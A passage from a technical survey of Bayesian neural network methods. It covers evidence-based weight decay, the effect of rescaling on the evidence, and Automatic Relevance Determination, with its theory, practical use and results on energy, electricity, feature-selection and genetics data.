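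To measure the problem, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on FashionMNIST and made 20 copies with randomly rescaled units. The scale of a typical unit was multiplied or divided by up to about 2.7, and the outputs stayed the same to within rounding error. They computed the evidence with a diagonal curvature matrix.

| Across the 20 copies | Standard method | After balancing |
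|---|---|---|
| Largest $\alpha$ divided by smallest | 4.14 | 1.00 |
| Range of the log evidence | 34,700 | Below 0.02 |
| Largest difference in any predicted probability | 0.26 | 0.000001 |

Rescaling could also reverse a choice between architectures. On CIFAR-10, the balanced evidence favoured a network of width 64 over one of width 128. When Pal and Rai rescaled the narrow network strongly and the wide one mildly, the standard evidence favoured the wide one in all 400 comparisons. When they rescaled both equally strongly, the ranking almost never changed.

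These random rescalings changed $\ln\alpha$ much more than ordinary training did. Its standard deviation was 0.356 across the rescaled copies, but only 0.016 across 20 networks trained from different starting points with the same settings. A practitioner who always trains the same way may never notice the problem. It is more likely to affect comparisons between networks trained with different optimisers or different amounts of weight decay.

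Pal and Rai's test on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 is more informative, because they used the weights as training had left them. The network had no normalisation layers and very weak weight decay, and they approximated the curvature with KFAC. Over three training runs, balancing reduced the average negative log-likelihood on test data from 0.877 to 0.734, while accuracy stayed at about 77 per cent. The standard method's predictions were badly underconfident, with an average confidence of 53 per cent. Balancing raised this to 64 per cent, which is still too low.

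Residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 gained nothing, because training had already left them close to balanced. Their normalisation layers also break the symmetry, so Pal and Rai could apply the method only to the last layer. In all these experiments they balanced the units after training. They have not yet tried balancing them during training, when the resulting constants would change the weight decay.

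## Giving each input its own constant

In MacKay's three-group scheme, the weights from all the inputs still share a single constant, even though some inputs may have nothing to do with the target. MacKay points out that in a finite data set, even useless inputs show chance correlations with the target. A network with a shared constant fits those correlations. Raising the constant would suppress the useless inputs but also shrink the weights from the useful ones.

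### The ARD prior and its update

ARD splits the shared group into one group per input. Let $w_{jc}$ be the weight from input $c$ to hidden unit $j$, in a network with $h$ hidden units. All $h$ weights leaving input $c$ have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $1/\alpha_c$, so their part of the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\sum_c\alpha_c\sum_{j=1}^{h}w_{jc}^2$$

The hidden biases keep a constant of their own, and so do the output weights. A network with 20 inputs therefore has 22 constants. The update is the one for any weight group, applied to each input:

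$$\alpha_c=\frac{\gamma_c}{\sum_j w_{jc}^2},\qquad\gamma_c=h-\alpha_c\,\mathrm{trace}_c(\mathbf A^{-1})$$

Here $\gamma_c$, which lies between 0 and $h$, is the number of weights leaving input $c$ that the data determine. The rest of the training loop stays the same.

MacKay's argument from units now applies to each input separately: a change in one input's units changes only that input's constant.

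### How the feedback works

If the weights from one input are small after the first round of training, the sum in the denominator is also small, so $\alpha_c$ goes up and the next round shrinks the weights further. But a larger $\alpha_c$ also lowers $\gamma_c$, which tends to bring $\alpha_c$ back down. The outcome depends on whether the sum or $\gamma_c$ falls faster.

This is easy to calculate in an idealised case, the widget example with $m$ weights in a group. The data give independent measurements $d_1,\dots,d_m$ of the weights, each with noise of standard deviation 1. After a change of scale, this describes a linear model with uncorrelated inputs. For a network, where $m=h$, it is only a simplification.

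As with the widgets, each trained weight is $d_i/(1+\alpha)$ and $\gamma=m/(1+\alpha)$. The squared weights therefore fall faster than $\gamma$, and the update becomes

$$\alpha\;\leftarrow\;\frac{m}{\sum d_i^2}\,(1+\alpha)$$

The table follows $\alpha$ for three inputs with eight weights each, all starting from $\alpha=1$.

| Round | $\sum d_i^2=40$ | $\sum d_i^2=12$ | $\sum d_i^2=6.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
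| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 1.33 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.87 | 13 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1.98 | 51 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.00 | 515 |

The weights of the input with the smallest measurements keep shrinking, and after 20 rounds they are 0.2 per cent of their measured values. The weights of the other two inputs settle. An input with small weights is therefore switched off only if the multiplier $m/\sum d_i^2$ is at least 1.

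### The switching rule

The update stops changing $\alpha$ when both sides are equal, which gives

$$\alpha=\begin{cases}\dfrac{m}{\sum d_i^2-m}&\text{if }\sum d_i^2>m\\[2ex]\infty&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

An infinite constant fixes all the weights at zero and removes the input. If the input survives, its weights are the measured values multiplied by

$$\frac1{1+\alpha}=1-\frac m{\sum d_i^2}$$

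The formula is a known result for linear models. *Empirical Bayes Estimation for Lasso-Type Regularizers* (Yoshida and Watanabe, 2025) gives it for a single group, and *Convex vs nonconvex approaches for sparse estimation* (Aravkin, Burke and colleagues, 2013) derives it for many groups at once.

Suppose a network has 20 inputs with eight weights each. Two inputs matter, and each has $\sum d_i^2=400$. The other 18 are irrelevant and have an average $\sum d_i^2$ of 8, which is what noise alone produces. A shared constant would be 0.20 and would multiply every weight by 0.83, so the useful inputs would lose 17 per cent of their measured effect and the irrelevant ones would keep 83 per cent of the noise they fitted. With separate constants, the useful weights keep 98 per cent of their size. About ten of the irrelevant inputs have their weights set to zero, and about eight keep smaller, nonzero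 weights.

### How often an irrelevant input survives

If the true weights are all zero, $\sum d_i^2$ has a chi-squared distribution with $m$ degrees of freedom. Its mean is $m$, which is also the threshold, so an irrelevant input passes almost half the time when the group is large. The table gives probabilities calculated for the idealised case. The last column is for a weakly relevant input, whose true weights are all as large as the noise in measuring them.

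| Weights per input, $m$ | Chance that an irrelevant input survives | Average multiplier if it survives | Chance of losing the weakly relevant input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.03 |

With larger groups, ARD keeps slightly more irrelevant inputs but shrinks their weights more, and it is much less likely to drop an input that matters a little. ARD limits the harm from useless inputs well, but the inputs it keeps are a poor guide to which ones are useful. *Sparse Methods for Automatic Relevance Determination* (2020) reaches the same conclusion analytically for linear regression, where ARD needs extra regularisation or a threshold to produce a truly sparse model.

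More data don't change the probability that an irrelevant input survives. Its measured weights shrink, but the noise level and the threshold fall at the same rate. The estimated prior variance $1/\alpha$ still converges to zero, which makes the input harmless, but Aravkin and colleagues show that the probability that the estimate is exactly zero stays below one.

An exponential hyperprior on $1/\alpha$ can remove more irrelevant groups. In the units used here, a hyperprior with rate $\rho$ raises the threshold from $m$ to $m+2\rho$. For eight weights, $\rho=3.75$ reduces an irrelevant input's chance of surviving from 43 to 5 per cent, but raises the chance of losing the weakly relevant input from 11 to 52 per cent. Whether this is worthwhile depends on whether the goal is accurate predictions or a short list of inputs.

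### Several inputs at once

Real inputs are usually correlated, so the data do not determine their weights independently. In a linear model, the rule still works for one constant at a time. Faul and Tipping showed in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning* that, with all the other constants fixed, the evidence has a single maximum in the remaining one, and a closed formula gives its location.

*Efficient Network Automatic Relevance Determination* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) extended this to linear models with several outputs, in which the weights from one input to all $m$ outputs share a constant. The result has the same form as the switching rule, but each $d_i$ now measures what the input contributes beyond the inputs already in the model, divided by the uncertainty of that contribution.

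This leads to a faster algorithm, which starts with a few inputs, picks another at random and adds it if $\sum d_i^2$ exceeds $m$. It deletes any input already in the model that no longer meets this condition. The time needed for the matrix computation then grows with the cube of the number of inputs kept, rather than the number available. With 5,000 candidates and 50 kept, this computation is a million times smaller. However, whether an input is added or deleted depends on which others are in the model at that moment.

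For a single group, Yoshida and Watanabe give a test that requires no fitting. With unit noise, let $\Phi$ be the table of input values and $\mathbf y$ the targets. If the sum of squares of $\Phi^{\mathsf T}\mathbf y$ is no larger than the sum of squares of all the entries in $\Phi$, the constant goes to infinity. The test also applies to penalties on the absolute values of the weights. It assumes that the evidence has only one peak, which they proved for special cases and suspect is true in general.

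That suspicion is wrong for ordinary weight decay, because MacKay's conflicting measurements give the evidence two peaks. For example, two weights have input values 10 and 1, and each is measured once, with targets 0 and 10. The two sums are 100 and 101, so the test gives an infinite $\alpha$. But the evidence is far higher at $\alpha\approx0.02$, because if both weights are zero, the target of 10 is ten standard deviations from zero. The test is safe when the inputs are uncorrelated and equally scaled.

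### The relevance vector machine and Gaussian processes

Two well-known methods outside neural networks use the same prior. Tipping (2001), in *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine*, gave each weight its own constant. The model is a weighted sum of fixed functions, one centred on each training example, so it starts with as many weights as data points. The update is $\alpha_i=\gamma_i/w_i^2$, which is the ARD update with $m=1$. Many of the constants tend to infinity, and the method deletes the corresponding functions. The remaining examples are called "relevance vectors".

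Tipping's models were very sparse, even though the table above gives an irrelevant weight a 32 per cent chance of surviving. Much of this sparsity probably comes from overlap between the functions, since once a few of them account for the data, their neighbours add little. The relevance vector machine also differs from input ARD in that it selects training examples rather than input variables.

Gaussian processes inherited ARD more directly. A Gaussian process is a prior placed on the function itself, without any weights. It specifies how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated, and the usual formula is

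$$k(\mathbf x,\mathbf x')=\sigma_f^2\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\sum_c\frac{(x_c-x_c')^2}{\ell_c^2}\Big)$$

Neal had shown that a network with one hidden layer and a suitably scaled prior becomes a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. In that limit, the constant $\alpha_c$ for each input $c$ determines a lengthscale $\ell_c$, which is roughly the distance one must move along that input before the function changes much. Weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{\alpha_c}$ make a tanh unit change over a distance of about $\sqrt{\alpha_c}$, so a large constant corresponds to a long lengthscale.

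The evidence for a Gaussian process with Gaussian noise has an exact formula, so the method needs no Laplace approximation. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026), a survey of the subject, gives an example with 120 data points and two inputs, of which only the first affects the target. Maximising the evidence gave lengthscales of about 1.7 for the first input and 140 for the second. The function's values at two points five units apart then have a correlation of 0.01 if the points are separated along the first input and 0.999 if they are separated along the second, so the fitted function is almost flat in the second direction.

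The lengthscale of a useless input rarely reaches infinity in practice, because the gradient of the evidence shrinks as the lengthscale grows and the optimiser stops at some large value. Cai therefore calls the result effective sparsity rather than exact sparsity. ARD ranks the inputs, and the user has to choose the cutoff.

### Using ARD in practice

The first step is to standardise the inputs. ARD adapts to each input's units, so this hardly affects the best fit, but it makes the constants comparable and gives training a sensible starting point. Without it, a large $\alpha_c$ could mean that an input is irrelevant or just that its numerical values are large.

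The starting constants should be small. Lisboa, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues (2019), in *The Partial Response Network*, trained a classification network to convergence with small constants before first updating them. This lets each input affect the fit before the feedback begins, which is especially useful for inputs that affect the target only in combination. If the target is the product of two inputs that are independent and symmetric around zero, neither input alone is correlated with the target, and a large initial constant could suppress both before the hidden units have learned to combine them. For Gaussian processes, Cai recommends starting each lengthscale near the median distance between data points along that input. In either model, one should repeat the fit from several starting points and distrust relevances that change from run to run.

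The choice of update formula affects the speed. Besides the usual update, Lisboa and colleagues give the alternative already mentioned for ridge regression, which for one input becomes

$$\alpha_c=\frac{h}{\sum_jw_{jc}^2+\mathrm{trace}_c(\mathbf A^{-1})}$$

This version can take much longer to settle. In the idealised case with $\sum d_i^2=m/2$, where $\alpha$ should go to infinity, ten rounds of the usual update take $\alpha$ from 1 to 3,070, while ten rounds of the alternative take it only to 6.6. Someone who stops the alternative early may see a moderate constant and wrongly conclude that the input is relevant. Husmeier's *Automatic Relevance Determination (ARD)* describes a third option, which adjusts the prior widths during training by a method similar to Manhattan updating, where each step has a fixed size and the gradient determines only its direction.

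After training, it helps to read $\alpha_c$ together with $\gamma_c$, as MacKay did, because the same $\alpha_c$ can occur with very different values of $\gamma_c$. Suppose an input has eight weights and $\alpha_c=100$. If the data determine each weight with a standard deviation of 0.01, $\gamma_c$ is 7.9, so the effect is small but well established. If the standard deviation is 0.3, $\gamma_c$ is 0.8 and the prior has almost switched the input off.

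To decide which surviving inputs to keep, one can add dummy inputs, either random numbers or copies of real inputs with their values shuffled across rows, and compare their apparent relevance with that of the real inputs. One dummy is too few, because in the idealised case its weights shrink to zero more than half the time, and then every surviving input ranks above it. With 19 dummies, an irrelevant input that behaves like them has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ranking above them all. If there are too few data to add 19 inputs at once, one can refit several times with a few new dummies each time.

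Shuffling also destroys an input's correlation with the other inputs, so a useless input that resembles a useful one can seem relevant when compared with its shuffled copy. Cai points to "knockoffs", synthetic inputs that imitate the correlations among the real ones but carry no extra information about the target. Standard knockoffs control the expected share of selected inputs that are irrelevant, which neither a cut-off on the constants nor a random dummy does.

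The last step is to delete the rejected inputs and train again. Lisboa and colleagues used ARD only as a soft first selection. They then split the trained network's output into functions of single inputs and of pairs, chose among these with a penalty on absolute weights, and retrained a smaller network. Retraining smoothed the fitted functions further because the uninformative inputs had been removed. It also provides a check on the selection, since a rise in error on held-out data means that at least one of the rejected inputs was useful.

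### Misreading relevances

**Correlated inputs.** If two inputs are identical, a hidden unit responds only to the sum of their weights. The prior variance of that sum is $1/\alpha_1+1/\alpha_2$, so the evidence determines the total variance but not how to divide it between the inputs. Tipping used this case to show that the evidence can have a ridge of equally good maxima, all with the same predictions. If the total is 4, one run may give each input a variance of 2, while another may give one input all 4 and switch the other off.

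Similar inputs behave almost like identical ones, and how the weight is divided between them depends on noise. A switched-off input may therefore contain a lot of information about the target, and ten near copies of an important input may each appear less relevant than a minor input that has no copies. MacKay justified maximising over all the constants together by expecting the relevances to be roughly independent, but strongly correlated inputs violate that assumption. The remedy is to judge such inputs together, by removing all of them and retraining.

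An input's relevance measures how rapidly the output changes along that input, not how much of the target the input explains. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection predictive model selection for Gaussian processes*, demonstrated this with a sum of eight sine curves, one for each input. The slowest curve was almost a straight line over the range of the data, while the fastest went through a full cycle. Each curve contributed the same variance to the target, so all eight inputs were equally important. In results averaged over 200 simulated data sets, with 300 training points, ranking by inverse lengthscale placed the nearly linear inputs far below the most curved ones.

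The same error is likely in a network, because small input weights and a large output weight can produce a straight line, but a full cycle needs larger input weights. The constants may still be right for prediction. Separate lengthscales often improve the fit, and Piironen and Vehtari object only to treating them as a measure of importance. When they removed each of the eight inputs in turn, the model's predictions changed by about the same amount each time.

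An alternative is to measure how sensitive the predictions are to small changes in each input. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis* (2017) tested two such measures on a similar problem. With normally distributed inputs, both measures gave all eight inputs nearly equal relevance. With uniformly distributed inputs, they gave the nonlinear inputs higher relevance, as ARD did. Leaving an input out is therefore the safer test, although it takes more computation.

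An input can be relevant without affecting the target. Netlab, a MATLAB toolbox that Lisboa and colleagues used, includes a demonstration by Nabney with three inputs. The target is $\sin(2\pi x_1)$ plus noise, so only $x_1$ affects it, but Nabney describes $x_2$ as having some relevance. That is possible only if $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$. In the energy competition, the time of year was among the most relevant inputs for hot-water use, although the date itself does not affect how much hot water people use.

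Zhang and colleagues describe a more serious version of this problem in genetics. One genetic variant can change the activity of several genes, and if the variant is missing from the data, those genes appear to be related. ARD cannot detect a missing common cause. Its relevances indicate which inputs help to predict the target under the conditions of the training data. Predicting what would happen after changing an input requires an experiment or causal assumptions.

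### The same feedback in networks without ARD

Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, used ARD to explain how networks with ordinary weight decay select their inputs. They trained networks with one hidden layer by gradient descent with added noise, which makes the final weights a sample from the posterior. In the main experiment, the target was the product of four inputs out of 35. After training, only 9 of the 512 hidden units correlated strongly with the target. In those nine, the weights from the four relevant inputs were much larger than the rest, even though the prior treated all 35 inputs alike.

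They started with a mean-field theory, a standard simplification from physics. It treats every hidden unit as an independent draw from one distribution and replaces the interactions between units with their average effect. The theory predicted roughly how much data the network needed before it began to learn, but greatly underestimated how fast the test error fell afterwards.

Göring and colleagues attribute the gap to competition between hidden units. A unit that happens to be slightly aligned with the target receives larger updates and becomes better aligned. This reduces the error that the other units could learn from, and weight decay then dominates in those units. The mean-field theory cannot represent this because it gives every unit the same average behaviour.

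Giving each input its own constant in the theory restored the effect. Apart from a weak hyperprior, the constant for input $c$ is one over the average of $w_c^2$ across the distribution of hidden units, which is the slower of the two updates above. Larger weights from a relevant input lower its constant, which allows the weights to grow further. The reverse happens for irrelevant inputs. With this change, the theory closely matched the measured test error over a wide range of data-set sizes and noise levels.

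The networks had no ARD prior, so the result suggests that ordinary training does some input selection when there is enough data. If so, explicit ARD should help most when data are too scarce for that selection to start, though Göring and colleagues did not test this. The feedback they describe concerns how the theory's equations converge, not how weights change during training. Their evidence comes from networks with one hidden layer and targets that depend on a few inputs or on one combination of inputs.

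In the theory, separate constants greatly reduce the effect of irrelevant inputs. Göring and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, and once the relevant inputs have a slight lead, the noise variance at which learning becomes possible is proportional to $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of relevant inputs. Without separate constants it is proportional to $1/\sqrt{dk}$, where $d$ is the total number of inputs. Increasing the inputs from 35 to 3,500, with the same four relevant ones, would therefore reduce the tolerable noise variance by a factor of ten without separate constants but leave it about the same with them.

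## What the method achieved on real data

Researchers have applied ARD and the evidence framework to energy use, electricity demand, drug compounds, genetic markers and image networks. These studies give good reason to think that ARD works, but they show much less about how much it improves results, because most don't compare it with the same network using a single well-tuned weight decay constant.

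### The 1993 energy competition

MacKay used ARD to win a forecasting competition that the American Society of Heating, Refrigeration and Air Conditioning Engineers ran from December 1992 to April 1993. Part A supplied hourly records from a large building for September to December 1989. The inputs were temperature, humidity, sunshine and wind. The three targets were electricity (A1), cooling water (A2) and heating water (A3), with 2,926 records for each. Entrants had to predict the next 54 days, or 1,282 hours, from the weather and the calendar. The score was the root-mean-square error as a percentage of the target's mean.

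A large building warms and cools slowly, so past weather matters, but it was unclear how much of it to include. MacKay therefore gave the networks the current values of all four weather readings, their moving averages over 2.5, 24 and 72 hours, and a 144-hour moving average of temperature. Eight more inputs described the time and the calendar, for a total of 25. Each input had its own constant, and the hidden biases, the output weights and the noise had one each, so every network had 28 constants.

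MacKay removed glitches in the data by hand, then trained on a random quarter of the records, partly to save time, and kept the rest for validation. He trained about twenty networks for each problem. Each had 4 to 8 hidden units and took about a day to train on a Sun 4 workstation. The evidence values proved unreliable, so he ranked the networks by validation error. The final predictions came from committees, which average the outputs of several networks, and he chose each committee's size to minimise validation error. Every committee did clearly better on the validation data than its best member.

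In part B, the target was the reading of a solar sensor that turns to follow the sun, and the inputs included readings from four cheaper fixed sensors. The 900 test records came from gaps within the same period as the 2,444 training records, so the task was interpolation. The table gives the percentage errors for both parts.

| Target | ARD | ARD switched off | Runner-up | Median entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
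| A1, electricity | 10.3 | 11.4 | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| A2, cooling water | 13.0 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| A3, heating water | 15.2 | 14.2 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| B, solar sensor | 3.20 | – | 2.75 | 6.19 |

The simple average over the four targets is 10.4 for MacKay and 14.5 for the runner-up. Excluding the heating water target, the averages are 8.8 and 9.2, so most of the winning margin came from that target.

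### Where the winning margin came from

MacKay estimated ARD's contribution by continuing to train the committees' networks with just three constants, one for each of the usual weight groups. Their validation error rose by 5 to 30 per cent. Networks that continued training under ARD did not overfit in this way. On the competition's test data, however, switching ARD off raised the error by 10 per cent for electricity and 4 per cent for cooling water, but reduced it by 7 per cent for heating water.

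One reason for the difference is how MacKay chose the validation data. Because the training records were a random quarter of all hours, most validation hours had training hours close by. Validation error therefore measured how well a network filled gaps within the autumn, while the competition tested predictions for the following winter. For all three targets, the error over the test period was about twice that over the training months. MacKay suspected that the networks had fitted local trends in the training data, so ARD had not eliminated overfitting.

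One can also use the published scores to separate a constant offset from the rest of the error. The squared score is the square of the average error plus the square of the remaining variation, which gives the following figures in per cent.

| Target and entry | Score | Average error | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, ARD | 10.3 | 8.1 | 6.4 |
| A1, ARD off | 11.4 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| A1, runner-up | 11.8 | 10.5 | 5.4 |
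| A2, ARD | 13.0 | −6.4 | 11.3 |
| A2, ARD off | 13.5 | −7.4 | 11.3 |
| A2, runner-up | 13.0 | −5.9 | 11.6 |
| A3, ARD | 15.2 | −5.8 | 14.1 |
| A3, ARD off | 14.2 | −3.5 | 13.8 |
| A3, runner-up | 30.6 | −27.3 | 13.8 |

The runner-up predicted 27 per cent too little heating water use on average, but otherwise tracked its variation as well as MacKay's networks did. MacKay's networks correctly predicted that the building would use more heating water at a given temperature in the test period than in the training period. Most other entries did not predict this increase.

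The networks predicted the shift with or without ARD in the last stage of training, so the penalty used in that stage can't explain the lead on A3. But this comparison doesn't isolate ARD's effect, because the networks with ARD switched off started from weights trained under ARD and used inputs that ARD had helped select. MacKay thought ARD's greatest contribution might have been to guide the choice of inputs with long time delays. That is plausible, but confirming it would require training new networks on the same inputs with a single tuned weight decay constant.

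For electricity, the average error accounts for about 60 per cent of MacKay's squared error. The building turned out to be a university engineering centre in Texas. Students stayed away for a couple of weeks after the staff holiday ended on 1 January, and the computer science department had moved out. No choice of weight decay could have enabled the model to predict either change.

MacKay came second on part B for a different reason. The worst tenth of the predictions produced 69 per cent of the squared error. MacKay blamed the random choice of training records, which had left gaps in the training data.

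The win shows that a network with many inputs and 28 automatically chosen constants could beat other forecasters' predictions in 1993. MacKay used three quarters of the records to choose the networks, so the result isn't evidence that validation data is unnecessary.

### Whether useless inputs still need to be removed

If ARD suppresses useless inputs well enough, removing them should make little difference to the predictions. Hippert and Taylor (2010), in *An evaluation of Bayesian techniques for controlling model complexity and selecting inputs*, tested this on forecasts of midday electricity demand. They used two samples from England and Wales, two from Rio de Janeiro, one from a utility in the United States and one from a utility in Slovakia. The inputs were recent demand, the weather and the day of the week, with 20 inputs for England and Wales and 14 for most other samples.

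All their networks had ARD priors, but they varied how they chose the inputs and the number of hidden units. For each choice, they trained the final network 20 times and averaged the percentage errors on test data. The last row shows a simple forecast that repeats the demand from the same day a week earlier.

| Method | England 1 | England 2 | Rio 1 | Rio 2 | US | Slovakia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
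| All inputs; hidden units by validation | 1.35 | 2.19 | 1.75 | 2.13 | 2.17 | 3.13 |
| Least relevant inputs removed; hidden units by validation | 1.34 | 2.22 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Inputs and hidden units by validation | 1.44 | 2.34 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 2.11 | 3.02 |
| All inputs; hidden units by evidence | 1.67 | 2.23 | 1.90 | 2.25 | 3.29 | 2.84 |
| Last week's demand | 1.80 | 3.12 | 4.07 | 4.41 | 5.10 | 4.11 |

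Removing the inputs that ARD ranked lowest changed the error by at most 0.06 percentage points. Choosing inputs by validation error alone gave similar accuracy but took far more computation. For the first English sample, it required training 16,720 networks, compared with 1,600 for removing inputs in ARD's order and 80 for keeping them all.

The result supports ARD as a substitute for input selection, although the test was not a demanding one. The English weather inputs resembled those that the transmission company already used in its own forecasts, so probably few of them were useless. Because every network had ARD priors, we can't tell from the study whether ARD did better than a single shared weight decay constant would have.

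A contest in 2003 was a much harder test. *Result Analysis of the NIPS 2003 Feature Selection Challenge*, by Guyon, Gunn and colleagues, reports that 78 research groups submitted predictions for its five classification problems. The organisers had added artificial inputs, called probes, that looked like the real ones but carried no information about the class.

| Data set | Subject | Inputs | Share of probes | Training examples |
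|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcene | Mass spectrometry | 10,000 | 30% | 100 |
| Dexter | Text | 20,000 | 50% | 300 |
| Dorothea | Drug discovery | 100,000 | 50% | 800 |
| Gisette | Handwritten digits | 5,000 | 30% | 6,000 |
| Madelon | Artificial | 500 | 96% | 2,000 |

Radford Neal and Jianguo Zhang won the NIPS 2003 feature selection challenge using Bayesian models with ARD priors. Running ARD on tens of thousands of inputs would have taken too much computation, so they first reduced each problem to a few hundred inputs at most. They either selected inputs by testing each one separately for an association with the class, or used principal component analysis, which replaces the inputs with a few combinations that capture most of their variation. They then fitted the models by sampling from the posterior instead of maximising the evidence.

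The next table compares several entries from the first deadline. Each entry's error is the mean of its error rates in the two classes, averaged over the five problems.

| Entry | Error | Share of inputs used | Probes among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neal and Zhang, networks and trees | 6.84% | 80.3% | 47.8% |
| Neal, networks, few inputs | 8.20% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
| Neal, networks, many inputs | 8.21% | 60.3% | 28.5% |
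| Neal, networks, nearly all inputs | 8.43% | 96.8% | 56.7% |
| Torkkola and Tuv, inputs chosen by random forests | 9.07% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Zhili and Li, support vector machine | 9.21% | 29.5% | 21.7% |

Neal's three network entries had nearly the same error, although the share of inputs they used ranged from 5 to 97 per cent. This agrees with the electricity results and extends them to problems where more than half of the inputs were pure noise. (An entry based on principal components counts as using every input that contributes to them.)

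The winning entry owed part of its lead to Dirichlet diffusion trees, which Neal and Zhang used for some of the problems. These trees are a Bayesian clustering method rather than a neural network, but they also had an ARD prior. The entry's lead over Neal's network with few inputs was largest on Arcene (13.3 per cent error against 16.6) and Dorothea (8.5 against 10.6). The trees also learned from the inputs of the test examples, which the rules allowed but few entrants tried.

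Support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin, also coped with useless inputs, without ARD's separate constant for each input. In *Feature Extraction*, a book about the challenge, Guyon and colleagues report that in their own experiments these machines did better on the challenge data when given all the inputs. Neal and Zhang make a more modest case for ARD in their chapter of the same book. They argue that because the model can learn to ignore inputs, the first selection can be less strict, which reduces the risk of discarding useful ones.

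They also warn that this first selection can itself cause overfitting. If one picks the inputs most strongly associated with the class and then fits a model to the same data, the model fits chance associations as if they were real, and its predictions are too confident. In the extreme case, the class looks predictable even though none of the inputs carries any information about it.

Removing inputs makes sense if they are expensive to measure or if the goal is a short list. In *Feature selection with annealing for shallow neural networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) remove them during training with a thresholding step that sets weak inputs exactly to zero. They choose between models with a new version of the Bayesian information criterion and report good results against classical methods on simulated and real data.

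### Choosing the number of hidden units

The fourth row of the electricity table gives the results of using the evidence to choose the number of hidden units, which Hippert and Taylor varied from 1 to 12. With all the inputs included, the evidence was highest for a single hidden unit on every sample. The resulting networks were less accurate than those chosen by validation on five of the six samples, even though the evidence method could also train on the validation data. On the American sample, their error was about 50 per cent higher. The single unit did better only on the Slovakian sample, which suggests that the relationship there was close to linear.

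Following Bishop, Hippert and Taylor point to the evidence's greater sensitivity to errors in the Hessian. Too few data points per weight is not a sufficient explanation. On the first English sample, the evidence method had 840 training days. A network with four hidden units and 20 inputs has 89 weights and biases, which gives more than nine days per weight. Even the largest candidate had slightly more than three days per weight, and three is MacKay's rough minimum for the Gaussian approximation. Hippert and Taylor's formula also includes the correction for equivalent copies of a network, so a missing correction is not the explanation either.

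Choosing the network by its evidence worked much better with fewer inputs. Hippert and Taylor repeated the first English test with only the latest demand, the temperature and two weekend indicators as inputs. The evidence was now highest for four hidden units, which gave an error of 1.59 per cent, compared with 1.58 for the six units chosen by validation. The evidence method's error had been higher, at 1.67 per cent, with all 20 inputs, but four inputs were still too few for the best forecast.

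Other studies had also found the evidence unreliable for choosing the number of hidden units. According to Hippert and Taylor, Penny and Roberts (1999) found a correlation between evidence and test error on only two of eight data sets. It is safer to set the constants inside each network with the evidence and choose the number of hidden units by validation error, as MacKay did in 1993. The exact number may not matter much. On the first English sample, networks with ARD priors had similar errors with anywhere from 4 to 20 hidden units, although Hippert and Taylor caution that the larger ones can still overfit.

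### Using relevances to find out what matters

In part B of the energy competition, MacKay did not realise that the data came from solar sensors and added past readings and the time of the week to the inputs. ARD gave these inputs low relevance, and MacKay removed them without knowing why they were useless. The results for heating water in part A were harder to check but physically reasonable. The 72-hour average of humidity was relevant but current humidity was not, sunshine mattered over 24 hours, and none of the 2.5-hour averages seemed especially important.

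In the electricity study, the weekend indicators and a smoothed temperature ranked high, as a forecaster would expect. But in almost all the networks for the first English sample, demand three or five days earlier was among the three most relevant inputs, while demand four days earlier always came out as irrelevant. Hippert and Taylor had no clear explanation for this. Demand on neighbouring days is probably strongly correlated, which makes the individual relevances unreliable.

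They also tried adding a random input as a cut-off, but it always ranked last, so it gave no reason to remove any real input. They had to use validation error to decide when to stop removing inputs. On the first English sample, validation error was lowest with 17 inputs and stayed nearly flat until fewer than eight remained.

The challenge data provide a stricter check, because the organisers knew which inputs were probes. In Madelon, 480 of the 500 inputs were probes, and no input was informative by itself. According to *Feature Extraction*, Neal's entry with few inputs used 17 inputs, none of them probes. Its error was 7.7 per cent at the first deadline and 6.6 per cent after Neal added the validation examples to the training data. ARD succeeded here, but the best entries by other groups also avoided every probe.

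In *Bayesian Neural Networks for Genetic Association Studies of Complex Disease*, Beam, Motsinger-Reif and Doyle (2014) looked for genetic markers, positions where people's DNA differs by one letter, that affect the risk of a disease. Their network had five hidden units. Each marker had its own prior variance, which they sampled along with the weights. They counted a marker as relevant if its variance was likely enough to exceed the average variance under the prior.

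The first test used 6,000 simulated data sets, each with 1,000 patients, 1,000 healthy people and 1,000 markers, two of which affected the disease. A method succeeded if it found both. When the effects of the two markers added up, the network succeeded more often than either a chi-squared test of each marker or BEAM, a Bayesian search for interacting markers. When the effects depended more on particular combinations, BEAM did better than the network for the weakest effects and equally well for stronger ones.

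A second set of simulations used 50 markers, two of which affected the disease almost entirely through their combination. The network did better than boosted decision trees in 10 of 12 settings. BEAM succeeded in fewer than a quarter of the data sets in every setting. MDR, which tries every pair of markers, did well in all 12, but its running time grows too quickly for large studies.

These comparisons favour the network more than they should, because the methods were not held to the same false positive rate. Beam and colleagues report a rate of about 0.005 for the network in the first set of simulations, or about five false discoveries per data set among 998 irrelevant markers. The chi-squared test and BEAM used a threshold meant to keep the chance of even one false discovery below 5 per cent. In the second set, the network's rate was 0.06, or about three false discoveries among 48 irrelevant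 markers. The network's samples also came from a posterior that was deliberately flattened to make it easier to explore, so the resulting probabilities are not those of the stated model.

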